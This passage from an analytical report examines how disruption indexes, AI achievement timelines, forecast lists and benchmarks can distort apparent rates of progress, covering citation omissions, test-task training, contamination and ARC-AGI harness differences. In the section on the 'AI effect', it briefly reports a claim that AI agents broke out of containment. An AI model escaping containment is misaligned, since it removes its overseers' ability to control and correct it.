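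A second omission, of citations to published patent applications, made recent patents look too disruptive. US patents have also cited these applications since late 2000, and by 2015 they accounted for a quarter of all citations. The average index rises after 2005 if these citations are left out. With both omissions corrected, it falls slightly until 2005 and then stays about level.

The corrections had a larger effect on the number of highly disruptive patents. The number scoring above 0.75 fell by more than half between 1980 and 2010 in the uncorrected data, but more than doubled between 1980 and 2016 in the corrected data. But the US granted several times as many patents in 2016 as in 1980, so the number of disruptive patents could double while their share fell.

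Missing citations don't always raise the index. Suppose one later patent cites only the patent being measured, three cite both it and its predecessors, and four cite only the predecessors. The index is −0.25, but it falls to −0.5 if the citations from the last four are missing. *Towards Measuring Disruptive Innovation Across Countries* (2026) shows that omissions can bias the index in either direction, so researchers have to measure the effect in each dataset.

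### Records without references

Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, examined papers as well as patents, concentrating on records with no references. Such a record scores 1 as soon as anything cites it, because the database lists no predecessors that the citing work could also cite. The original charts of the score distribution omitted 972,161 papers and 142,362 patents with a score of 1 because of a fault in the plotting software, but the averages still included them.

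These are only 4.3% of the papers and 4.9% of the patents, but most other papers score close to zero. If 4.3% of papers score 1, they alone add 0.043 to the average, roughly the average score Park and colleagues give for papers.

Records without references became rarer over time. When Holst and colleagues removed everything with a score of 1, the decline in scores almost disappeared for papers and shrank for patents. They also checked the original documents for random samples of 100 papers and 100 patents that had a score of 1 and no recorded references, and found references in 93% of the papers and 98% of the patents. On this evidence, much of the decline came from better record-keeping.

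Park and colleagues disputed this in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025). They applied the critics' statistical model, which adjusts for records without references, to the original data. The index still fell by 0.082 for papers and 0.155 for patents. The fall for papers was about as large as the gap between an average paper and one that won a Nobel Prize.

Park and colleagues also objected to the critics' data. Holst and colleagues couldn't get the original database of papers, which is not open, so they did much of their work with a free one, SciSciNet. Park and colleagues matched its records to another database and found that 20% of the matched sample wasn't research. It included editorials, obituaries, 456 *For Dummies* guides and 26 children's books by Dr. Seuss, none of which would normally cite anything. Of the 100 papers that the critics had looked up, 48 were also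 in the original database, which had recorded the references correctly for 45 of them. The sample therefore provides little evidence of errors in the original data on papers.

This reply is weaker for patents, because both sides used the same patent database. The adjustment deals with patents that lost all their references, but a patent from 1985 that lost half of them to the 1976 cut-off still has some left and passes as normal. That probably explains part of the difference between the fall of 0.155 that Park and colleagues still find and the 0.04 that Macher and colleagues find after restoring the citations. (The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since one comes from a regression and the other from simple averages.)

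The two sides also use different scales. Holst and colleagues plotted the average index, and in SciSciNet the decline vanished once they removed the papers without references. Park and colleagues made the same exclusion in the same database but ranked the papers, and average disruptiveness fell by 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010. So many papers have nearly the same score that a small change in the index can move a paper past many others. For example, a rise of 0.082 takes a middle-ranked paper to the 93rd percentile. A decline can therefore be tiny on the index, which runs from −1 to 1, but large in rank. Neither side has shown which scale matches what people mean by disruption.

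*Nature* published the critique and the reply on 12 August 2026. The critique's title was softened to say that artefacts "can partially drive" the decline. The critics' university, VUB, still states that almost all of the decline disappears after correction, though it adds that this doesn't show science becoming more groundbreaking. INSEAD, Park's business school, states that more than 100 independent studies have found declining disruptiveness. Studies that use the same incomplete records can all repeat the same error, so studies that don't use citations are more persuasive. In October 2026, Curry wrote in *Meta Morsels 3* that the dispute was not fully resolved but that there were signs of a possible compromise.

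The index can mislead even when the records are complete. Alexander Petersen and colleagues argue in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024) that it falls as research grows, because later papers have more work to cite and are more likely to cite a predecessor. In the example that scored 0.2, if eight later patents instead of four cited only predecessors, the index would be 2/14, or 0.14, though the invention was no less original. The Economist's *Maybe scientific progress isn't slowing after all* reports that, after reanalysing the data, Petersen and colleagues claimed disruptiveness may even have risen between 2005 and 2015. *What do we know about the disruption index in scientometrics?* (2023) points out that companies may also have reasons not to cite all the earlier inventions they know of.

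### Comparing the words of patents

In *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run* (2021), Bryan Kelly, Dimitris Papanikolaou, Amit Seru and Matt Taddy used the text of US patents, instead of citations, to measure their importance. They compared each patent with those from the previous five years and the following ten. An important patent uses language unlike that of earlier patents but similar to that of later ones. Its score is its similarity to later patents divided by its similarity to earlier ones. If those similarities are 0.3 and 0.1, the patent scores 3. If both are 0.3, it scores 1.

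The fixed windows limit hindsight bias. A patent from 1890 has ten years to influence others, the same as one from 1990, and any fame it gained after 1900 doesn't count. The word weights also avoid using later knowledge. Text comparisons usually give rare words more weight because they distinguish a patent better than common ones. But when a pioneering patent introduces a term that later becomes widespread, the term is common in the collection as a whole and would get little weight. Kelly and colleagues therefore measured how rare each word was before the patent appeared.

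They called the highest-scoring tenth of patents breakthroughs and counted them per head of the US population from 1840. The count rises in waves, driven by electricity and transport in the 1880s, chemicals and electricity in the 1920s and 1930s, and computers and communications after 1980. This pattern differs from both Huebner's long decline and the steady acceleration on Kurzweil's chart.

It doesn't necessarily contradict Park and colleagues, who averaged over all patents. If the number of patents triples and the number of breakthroughs doubles, breakthroughs per head can rise while the average patent becomes less original. The disruption index seems to detect something that experts recognise, since 37 landmark patents identified by Kelly and colleagues average 0.270 on it, compared with 0.123 for all patents. This check involves some hindsight, though, because people chose the landmarks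 after the fact.

The text measure still misses inventions that nobody patents, including those that companies keep secret and those researchers only publish. It undervalues ideas that take more than ten years to catch on, and it can count fashionable new vocabulary as new technology. Changes in patent law can also distort its count of breakthroughs. Before choosing the breakthroughs, Kelly and colleagues subtracted each year's average from the patents' scores to allow for changes in language and in the quality of scanned text, so the result can't show whether patents in general became more or less important.

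Fixed windows delay complete scores for the newest items. With a ten-year window, a patent from 2020 can't have a complete score until 2030, and shortening the window for recent patents brings back recency truncation. The window also has to be equally complete in both directions. The index of Park and colleagues allowed every patent five years of later citations but still went wrong because earlier citations were missing.

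Like Macher and colleagues, anyone who counts achievements can give people equal time to recognise each item and publish the trend with and without the correction. The compiler of a list of AI achievements could count for each year only the results that specialists singled out within twelve months, and plot that count beside the usual one made in hindsight.

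## Timelines of AI achievements and lists of forecasts

A timeline of AI "firsts" is a kind of invention count, and a compiler can change its trend with two or three entries. A short timeline might start with 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, and 2016, when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the best Go players. The next entries might be 2025, when AI reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, and 2026, when OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The gaps are 19 years, 9 years and 1 year, so progress seems to accelerate, as it does on Kurzweil's chart.

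But the compiler might also include AI victories at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, poker in 2017 and the video game Dota 2 in 2019. The gaps between entries would then be 14, 5, 1, 2, 6 and 1 years, with no clear trend. If the compiler left out games altogether, only the two mathematical entries would remain.

The longer list has a lull between 2019 and 2025, even though language models became able to write essays and computer code in those years. Those abilities improved a little with each model, so they have no obvious date, and a timeline of firsts tends to omit them. Game victories are easy to record, as are the space shuttle flights in Huebner's data.

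### Counting the mathematical results of 2026

According to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026), a landmark conjecture used to fall "perhaps once a decade". The article then lists results that AI systems helped to produce in ten days of November 2026. They include a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis (a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers), near-simultaneous proofs about how hard certain algebraic problems are to compute, a candidate theory of quantum gravity, a proposed definition of the standard model of particle physics, and a stream of smaller conjectures, some solved by a 16-year-old using AI on a laptop.

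The inclusion rule for November is unstated and much looser than the one for earlier decades, since it covers proposals and small conjectures as well as proofs and landmark problems. The ten days were also exceptional, so they can't give a typical rate. Still, the increase doesn't depend on the loose rule. If the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes problem had been the only landmark problems solved in all of 2026, the rate would be twenty times the old one.

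Comparisons between months are much less reliable. In October OpenAI released 372 mathematical papers at once, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) discussed the next day in *The Mathocalypse*. This release is one entry in a timeline that counts announcements but 372 in one that counts papers. The choice of unit therefore determines whether the timeline shows progress rising or falling between October and November.

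Weighting the results by how long each problem had been open doesn't remove the difficulty. Herbst (2026), in *167 Years, Then a Week*, added up those times and got "twenty-six thousand years of waiting", answered or claimed in nineteen months. The Riemann hypothesis contributes 167 years, or 0.6% of the total. Two obscure problems that had each been open for a century would together count for more, even if hardly anybody had worked on them.

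Even the date and author of a single timeline entry can be in dispute. On 8 September, Mills (2026) reported on the Navier–Stokes solution in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, and Washenko (2026) called the credit for it "murky" in *What's going on with OpenAI and the Navier-Stokes controversy?*. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had already used AI tools, including one of OpenAI's, to solve a closely related problem. Awan (2026) explains in *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?* that OpenAI began its own attempt after hearing rumours of their work. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI's model had learned from his sessions with the company's tool, and OpenAI replied that his prompts from the preceding two months could not have influenced it.

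OpenAI's solution also allowed an outside force to act on the fluid. The prize rules permit this, but the better-known question is about the equations without one, and Buckmaster and Alpöge, two mathematicians working with AI, answered that question in November. Someone compiling a timeline could reasonably credit the achievement to OpenAI in September or to the two mathematicians in November.

### The AI effect and its opposite

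The "AI effect" is the habit of no longer calling a task intelligent once a machine can do it. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) describes a current version. He writes that twenty years ago, even sceptical computer scientists would have agreed that the time to panic was when AI agents broke out of containment and solved Millennium Prize problems, a group of famous problems that includes Navier–Stokes. Now that both have happened, he writes, some people say that nobody ever doubted it, and name something else that would impress them.

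If people who compile timelines of AI achievements dropped each task as soon as a machine mastered it, their timelines would always be empty and AI would never seem to progress. Dropping tasks more gradually removes more old achievements than recent ones, which makes steady progress look like acceleration. The same thing happens when compilers remember recent achievements best.

Compilers also add tasks because machines have just done them. Hardly anyone in 2025 would have put most of the results in OpenAI's October papers on a list of future AI milestones. Compilers don't add the tasks that machines have just failed. In September, Awan reports, OpenAI tried its system on all the remaining Millennium Prize problems before moving the agents to Navier–Stokes. A timeline of firsts lists only the problem they solved. Dropping old tasks and adding new ones both make the recent past look busier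 than it was.

### Thirty-two tasks chosen in 2016

Choosing the tasks in advance prevents both habits. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) surveyed 352 machine-learning researchers in May and June 2016 about when AI would be able to do each of 32 tasks. Grace and colleagues had developed the questions through interviews with people in the field. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year of choosing to.

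Patrick Levermore (2023), of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, later judged which tasks AI had publicly achieved by February 2023. Eight of the 32 tasks illustrate the specific definitions and mixed results.

| Task | Standard | Years from 2016 to an even chance, as forecast | Achieved by February 2023? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angry Birds | Beat the best human players on new levels | 3 | No |
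| Poker | Win the World Series of Poker | 3.6 | Yes |
| Laundry | Fold as well and as fast as a typical clothes-shop employee | 5.6 | No |
| Factual questions | Beat an expert who has internet access | 7.2 | Yes |
| Transcription | Match a typical person on noisy, accented speech | 7.8 | Yes |
| Simple programs | Write clear, efficient code from a specification and examples | 8.2 | Yes |
| History essay | Get high grades at secondary school and pass plagiarism detectors | 9.6 | No |
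| Mathematical research | Routinely find and prove theorems fit for top journals | 43.4 | No |

Levermore counted ten achieved tasks and estimated that the researchers had expected about nine. He also tested whether they had the overall speed right, using the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast probabilities and outcomes, where lower is better. The researchers scored 0.21, and the score got worse when Levermore made all their dates 1.5 times further away or 1.5 times closer. This suggests that up to early 2023, AI was progressing on these tasks at about the speed researchers had expected. But the outcomes were hard to judge, so his 90% confidence interval for the number achieved ran from 7 to 15.

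The mix of tasks also mattered. Eight of the 32 tasks concerned games, perhaps because the survey took place two months after AlphaGo's victory. The researchers had given eight of the 32, four of them games, at least an even chance of being achieved by early 2023. According to Levermore's results, AI had achieved three of the four other tasks but only one of the games, poker. A list of only games would have suggested that the researchers expected too much.

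Some of the game tasks may have been feasible even though nobody had done them, since leading laboratories had little reason to spend a year on a game like Angry Birds. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, instead asked when milestones would be "achieved and made public". That is easier to check, but the date depends on what laboratories choose to attempt and publish.

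For the 2023 survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) kept all 32 tasks whether or not AI had already achieved them, so the AI effect couldn't shorten the list. They also added seven tasks, five of them in software or AI research: building a payment website, patching a security flaw, fine-tuning a language model, writing a machine-learning paper, and replicating one. The other two were wiring a house and solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem.

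Researchers in 2023 expected the mathematical problem to take AI 27 years, but OpenAI solved one in three years. The task requires a solution "without more input from humans", and OpenAI staff redirected agents towards Navier–Stokes during the experiment and shared promising findings between groups, so a strict judge might not count the result. Even then, the forecast would be accurate only if a qualifying solution took more than twenty years longer.

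It is less clear whether AI has achieved the mathematical research task from 2016. OpenAI's October papers suggest that AI can prove many publishable theorems, but the task also requires AI to come up with the theorems, and many of those papers answered questions that mathematicians had already asked.

### Eighteen months of forecasts

In October 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, by the writer Benjamin Todd, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The forecasts came from Todd himself, AI experts, the public and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events.

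| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time, in hours of human work | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours by spring 2026 |
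| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Effect on GDP and employment | No large effect yet (most forecasters) | No large effect yet |

The largest surprises were on benchmarks that a computer can mark. Developers can train models on these tasks by rewarding correct answers, so a list of such benchmarks probably favours the areas where AI improves fastest. This can't fully explain the surprises, because revenue also beat the forecast and developers can't train a model directly on revenue. But the only quantity in the table that covers the whole economy changed as most people expected. Todd's title is right about mathematics, programming and revenue, but there is much less evidence for it elsewhere.

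It also depends on whose forecasts one scores. The median forecaster in a survey discussed in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* expected 40% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025, and the result was 40.7%. Todd had expected only 32% by the end of 2026. The survey's forecasters were 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a benchmark of computer security tasks.

*Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) records "the loudest public predictions about AI". By September 2026 it had settled five of them, and only one, the olympiad gold medal, was a success. The failures included Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Loud predictions tend to be bold, so this inclusion rule selects for forecasts that fail, and someone who read only this list would think that AI had disappointed.

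Some lists track social outcomes instead. AI Progress Tracker's *Machines of Loving Grace Tracker* (2026) follows 18 predictions about health, poverty and democracy from a 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. In November 2026 the average score was 17.9 out of 100. The scores are judgements, and Amodei expected the medical advances five to ten years after the arrival of powerful AI, so a low score now doesn't mean that AI is behind schedule. Readers can't learn much about the mathematical results of 2026 from this list, or about cancer mortality from Todd's.

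Weighting also affected the grading of *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI reaches superintelligence during 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, by Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's speed when averaged over categories of prediction. The average over individual predictions was 75%, and their median was 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred the average over categories, and by July 2026 new data had raised their overall estimate to about 75%.

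### A broad milestone with later dates

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts and superforecasters about a much broader milestone, artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90% of their economically useful non-physical tasks. Running the system must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

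The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming this happens, the median expert's date for it was 2050, and the median superforecaster's was 2047. Including the experts' 20% chance that it doesn't happen would move their even-odds date to roughly 2057, when their conditional probability reaches about 62.5% (80% of 62.5% is 50%).

The same panel expected AI to complete software tasks of 3 to 4 hours, 80% of the time, by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the research organisation METR reported a model that could already complete tasks of 3 hours and 6 minutes. AI therefore reached this narrow milestone more than seven months early, although the panel gave a distant date for the broad one.

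The two are compatible. A milestone that covers every occupation isn't reached until AI passes the test in the last one. If AI had a 90% chance of passing in each of ten occupations by some year, and the chances were independent, it would have only a 35% chance of passing in all ten. Real occupations are not independent, since a better model helps with many of them, so the true chance would be higher. The definition also requires a product on sale within a price limit, and more than half the panel must agree that it qualifies.

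But the late dates are opinions and don't measure how fast AI is progressing. Respondents also react strongly to wording. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2047. When asked the nearly identical question of when machines could fully automate every occupation, they gave even odds only by 2116. Researchers' long-range dates have also been badly wrong. In a December 2024 survey cited by Todd, the median researcher didn't expect AI to solve a problem comparable to the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. The panel answered before the mathematical results of autumn 2026 and might well give earlier dates today.

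### When the easiest items resolve first

A list fixed in advance can also show a false trend as AI works through it. If AI's ability rises by one step every year, a list with six tasks at the first step, three at the second, one at the third and one at the sixth would give yearly counts of 6, 3, 1, 0, 0 and 1, which looks like a slowdown. A list with one easy task and six hard ones would make the same steady improvement look like an acceleration.

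Forecasts with deadlines cause a related error, because a question can resolve as yes at any time before the deadline but as no only after it has passed. For example, if there are 100 questions about whether something will happen within five years, and 50 of the events happen, ten in each year, then 20 questions will have resolved after two years, all as yes. The 50 questions about events that don't happen will all resolve at the end of the five years. Anyone who scored only the resolved questions would report a success rate of 100% after two years and 50% after five.

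Some questions on real lists also take longer to resolve than others. Prieto (2023) studied 111 questions about AI progress that the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019 from the forecasting site Metaculus, with horizons from six months to more than six years. By June 2023, 69 had clear answers. The other 42 probably included most of the long-range questions, so a score based on the 69 is weak evidence of how well people forecast distant events.

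Writing new forecasts every year keeps a list from running out, but the success rate is then a weak measure of how fast AI is improving. The State of AI Report, an annual review, makes about ten predictions for the following year, and 33 of its 69 predictions between 2018 and 2025 were full successes. If the predictions become more ambitious as AI improves faster, about half can keep coming true at any pace.

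Results that keep beating forecasts show acceleration only if the forecasts were based on a constant pace of progress. Some forecasts that Todd published in March 2025 come close to meeting this condition, because they were meant to show where existing trends would lead by the end of 2026. Todd judges that about three were on track and three or four were too low. But Todd had often chosen a figure between those implied by a slower old trend and a faster recent one, so the low forecasts mainly suggest that the faster trend continued.

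A better mix of tasks would make such comparisons more informative. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) lists two tasks in each of five areas (game play, logistics, video, game design and mathematics). In each area, one task had about an 80% chance of success by the end of the year and the other about 20%, so the expected total was five out of ten. Because only five tasks were easy, a total of eight would have to include hard tasks from at least three areas, which rapid progress in mathematics alone could not produce.

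## How benchmarks enter and leave the record

Benchmark designers choose tasks in advance, so they can't base the choice on which capabilities later become famous. But they usually look for tasks that current models can't do, and people stop using a benchmark once models can do nearly all of its tasks. This makes the benchmark endogenous, meaning that its content, difficulty or survival depends on the models it measures.

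### Choosing tasks that models fail

Most benchmarks consist of tasks that a computer can grade, such as mathematics problems with a numerical answer. AI tends to improve fastest on such tasks, so benchmarks probably overstate how fast it improves at work in general. Suppose AI improves by two units a year at gradable work and by half a unit at other work. If half of all work is gradable, the average gain is 1.25 units a year, but a set of benchmarks in which nine tenths of the tasks are gradable would show a gain of 1.85. That error is the same every year, so it doesn't make progress appear to accelerate unless developers shift their effort towards gradable tasks over time.

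Designers also tend to drop questions that current models answer correctly, which lowers those models' scores. Suppose two equally able models can each answer 600 of 1,000 candidate questions, and their successes are independent. If the designer keeps only the 400 questions that the first model failed, the first model scores 0% and the second scores 60%. If the second model came out a year later, it would look like a huge advance. Real models often fail the same questions, so the effect is smaller in practice, but it still exaggerates progress just after a benchmark's release. Anyone estimating a trend can avoid this by leaving out the models that the designer used to filter the questions.

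### Which benchmarks have a usable history

A benchmark can only show a trend if people keep testing models on it. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) covers 3,765 language and image processing benchmarks, of which only 51% had results from three or more dates. Its analysis of the shape of progress includes only the 654 benchmarks (17%) with at least five successive record scores spread over at least a year. This requirement favours benchmarks with gradual progress because it excludes those where scores jumped only once or never improved.

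Those 654 benchmarks gave 1,079 series of record scores, since some use more than one scoring method. Of these series, 460 grew fairly steadily, 378 rose early and then flattened, and 241 stayed flat before a sudden jump. Someone could pick benchmarks from this collection to support a claim of steady progress, a slowdown or a breakthrough. A flat stretch may mean that models reached the benchmark's ceiling, the technology stalled, or researchers lost interest.

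Ott and colleagues compared benchmarks by dividing each new record's gain by the total gain between the first result and the last. Each benchmark's gains therefore add up to 1, so a benchmark where the top score rose from 50% to 52% counts as much as one where it rose from 5% to 95%. Their maps can show when models improved on a benchmark but not by how much.

AI companies also filter the record when they choose which scores to publish. Akhtar and colleagues, using their saturation index, placed 29 of 60 benchmarks in the high or very high range. To find benchmarks, they began with 61 reports that major developers released between 2022 and 2025. The reports mentioned 190 benchmarks, but a benchmark found this way was eligible only if at least five reports mentioned it. If companies prefer to publish scores that have risen a lot, and drop a benchmark when its scores level off, their reports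 will overstate progress.

Companies' choices might also explain why a benchmark's age made so little difference to saturation in the study. Saturation was high for 43% of benchmarks released in the previous two years and for 55% of those more than five years old, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Benchmarks that saturated quickly may have fallen out of use before they grew old. Hiding the test questions made no clear difference either, though only four of the 60 benchmarks hid them. Benchmarks written by experts lasted better than others of similar age.

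The figure of 29 depends on how the index counts questions. The index compares the score gap between the best and fifth-best models with the error expected from a limited number of questions, but it treats a test with *n* questions as if it had only √*n*. If the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best 88% on a test of 10,000 questions, the index treats the test as having 100 questions and comes out at about 0.8, which counts as high saturation. With all 10,000 counted, it would be practically zero. When Akhtar and colleagues switched to the full number of questions, only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band, out of five. The ranking changed little, so their data are better evidence of which benchmarks are most saturated than of how many are saturated.

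### Training for the test task

Once a benchmark matters to developers, they prepare their models for it. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, distinguish this from training on the test questions themselves, which is cheating. A developer who trains for the test task chooses training material to suit the kind of test, for example by adding many multiple-choice questions. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a recent case, with 1,535 training tasks for agents that work through a computer's command line. The researchers checked these tasks for copies of 3,251 test items, including those in three versions of Terminal-Bench. Such a check can find overlapping questions, but the training still prepares the model for the same kind of work.

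Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured how much such preparation matters for comparisons over time. They took 56 open models that had been through general training only and tested them on MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on many subjects, and GSM8K, which has school mathematics problems. They then fitted the equation

*A* = *α* · max(0, log *C* − *c*) + *θN* + *r*

Here *A* is a model's accuracy, *C* is the amount of computation used to train it, *c* is the point at which scores start to rise above guessing, and *r* is the score from guessing. *N* is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so *θ* is the newer models' lead over older models trained with the same amount of computation. That lead was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

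They then gave every model the same extra training on relevant tasks, about 100,000 examples for MMLU and 600,000 for GSM8K. The older models improved much more, and the newer models' lead shrank to half a point on both benchmarks. In another experiment, they gave the extra training only to copies of the older models. The copies beat the originals by 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K, similar to the newer models' initial lead.

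The newer models' lead on MMLU depended heavily on the format of the questions. They did better when the researchers listed the four possible answers and asked for a choice. When the researchers instead checked which answer a model rated as most likely to follow the question, the lead fell below one point. The newer models were better at multiple-choice tests but didn't clearly know more than the older ones.

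Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues plotted the best accuracy available for each amount of training computation and measured how far models released after November 2023 had raised that line. Giving all the models equal preparation cut the area of improvement from 0.18 to 0.03 on MMLU and from 0.42 to 0.08 on GSM8K. This measure compares models at the same amount of computation, so it excludes gains from training with more. The models studied had at most 70 billion parameters and predate most of the advances in this report's timelines, so the share of progress due to preparation may be quite different now.

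As test preparation spreads through an industry, scores rise faster than general ability. Once every developer does it, this source of gains runs out and progress appears to slow.

Training on reworded test questions can raise a benchmark score almost as much as training on exact copies, so removing only the exact copies doesn't solve contamination. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) reports an experiment with murder mysteries from the reasoning benchmark MuSR. The open model Olmo 3 scored 66% before training on worked solutions to reworded mysteries and about 86% afterwards. Training on the exact mysteries gave 87%. Some of the gain may be a real improvement at murder mysteries, since a much stronger model had written the solutions, but it would be wrong to treat the 20 points as progress in reasoning generally.

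### How long a benchmark lasts

Commentators sometimes take ever shorter benchmark lifetimes as a sign of acceleration. But lifetimes also depend on how hard a benchmark is at launch. Suppose the best model's capability rises by one unit a year, and its score *s* follows a logistic curve with a slope of 1:

*s* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−(*x* − *d*)))

Here *x* is capability and *d* is the benchmark's difficulty, the capability at which a model scores 50%. Rearranging gives *x* − *d* = ln(*s*/(1 − *s*)). A score of 5% corresponds to −2.94 and a score of 95% to +2.94, so a benchmark that people start using at 5% and retire at 95% lasts 5.9 years. A score of 20% corresponds to −1.39, so a benchmark that people start using at that score lasts 4.3 years.

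| Best score at launch | Years until the best score is 95% | Average gain per year (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.5 | 12.5 |
| 5% | 5.9 | 15.3 |
| 20% | 4.3 | 17.3 |
| 50% | 2.9 | 15.3 |

If designers can't keep up with AI and each new benchmark starts at a higher score, lifetimes will shorten without any acceleration. Lifetimes also shorten if the tasks become more alike in difficulty, because models then master most of them at about the same time and the curve gets steeper. A slope of 2 would halve every lifetime in the table. Harder benchmarks can also hide an acceleration. If the launch score fell from 20% to 1% while progress became 74% faster, the lifetime would still be 4.3 years.

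The curve also makes a steady trend look uneven within a single benchmark. From a starting score of 5%, the yearly gains are 7.5, 15.5, 23.4, 22.8, 14.5 and 6.8 points. The same trend therefore looks like acceleration after three years and a slowdown after six. A commentator who moved to a new benchmark whenever scores on the old one began to flatten would keep missing the slowdowns.

### Three versions of ARC-AGI

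The AI researcher François Chollet devised ARC-AGI, a series of reasoning tests. Its designers look for tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people who tried the hidden tasks of version 1 scored 97% and 98%, and every task in version 2 was solved by at least two members of the public. Both versions consist of visual puzzles, while version 3 puts an AI agent into unfamiliar games without telling it the rules or the goal.

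ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI series, announced version 2 in March 2025 and version 3 a year later. In May 2025, Chollet and colleagues reported that OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on version 2. *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap* notes that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on version 3 in spring 2026. Later scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*.

| Model | Date (2026) | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
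|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 | 2 September | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| GPT-6.2 | 17 November | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

From GPT-5.6 to GPT-6.2, scores rose by one point on version 1 of ARC-AGI, about three on version 2 and 92 on version 3. Version 1 no longer separates the best models, since ten models that ARC Prize listed between June and November all scored exactly 98.5%.

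But the scores for version 3 come from different test setups. GPT-5.6's 7.8% was measured with the standard harness, the software that passes information between a model and the game. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* explains that this harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action. In July, OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* showed the effect of keeping that reasoning and summarising older parts of the conversation. ARC Prize replied that it used one standard setup to keep comparisons between companies fair.

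ARC Prize later added a second setup, the Provider Adapter, which lets a model use the memory features its company built for it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the largest GPT-6 model scored 62.7% on the standard harness, at a cost of about $26,000, and 99.9% with the adapter, for about $19,000. Both results seem useful, since someone choosing a product would want to know how well the model works with its own memory features, while someone comparing models may want them all to have the same ones.

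Comparisons over time have to use the same setup, and TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW's own launch coverage did not. That coverage compared GPT-6's 99.9%, scored on a different harness, with the previous model's 7.8% on the standard one. On the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, still a gain of 55 points in eight weeks.

The date on which AI "solved" version 3 also depends on which result is counted. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a custom agent that scored 100% on 29 July, but on public demonstration games. In September, GPT-6 scored less than one point short of 100% on hidden games using the adapter, but less than two-thirds on the standard harness.

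Version 2 took 17 months from its launch to reach a best score of 95%, and version 3 took five with the adapter. A steeper curve might explain the difference, but a higher launch score can't, because version 3 started lower. ARC Prize had expected AI to solve games but waste many moves. Instead, it saw results closer to all or nothing, because once a leading model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person.

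The two versions also give different measures of the step from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6. If both had a slope of 1, the step would be 0.4 units of capability on version 2 and 3.0 on version 3, even with the standard harness. If the two versions test the same ability, version 3's curve must be about seven times as steep. If they test different abilities, GPT-6 improved far more at exploring games than at solving puzzles. Either way, the short time version 3 lasted can't be converted into a rate of AI progress.

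### Sixty similar problems

In *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* (2026), Lizka, a researcher at the institute Forethought, argues that most benchmark scores have no natural unit. A typical benchmark is a mix of tasks, and the score is the fraction a model completes, so how much an improvement raises the score depends on which tasks the designer happened to include.

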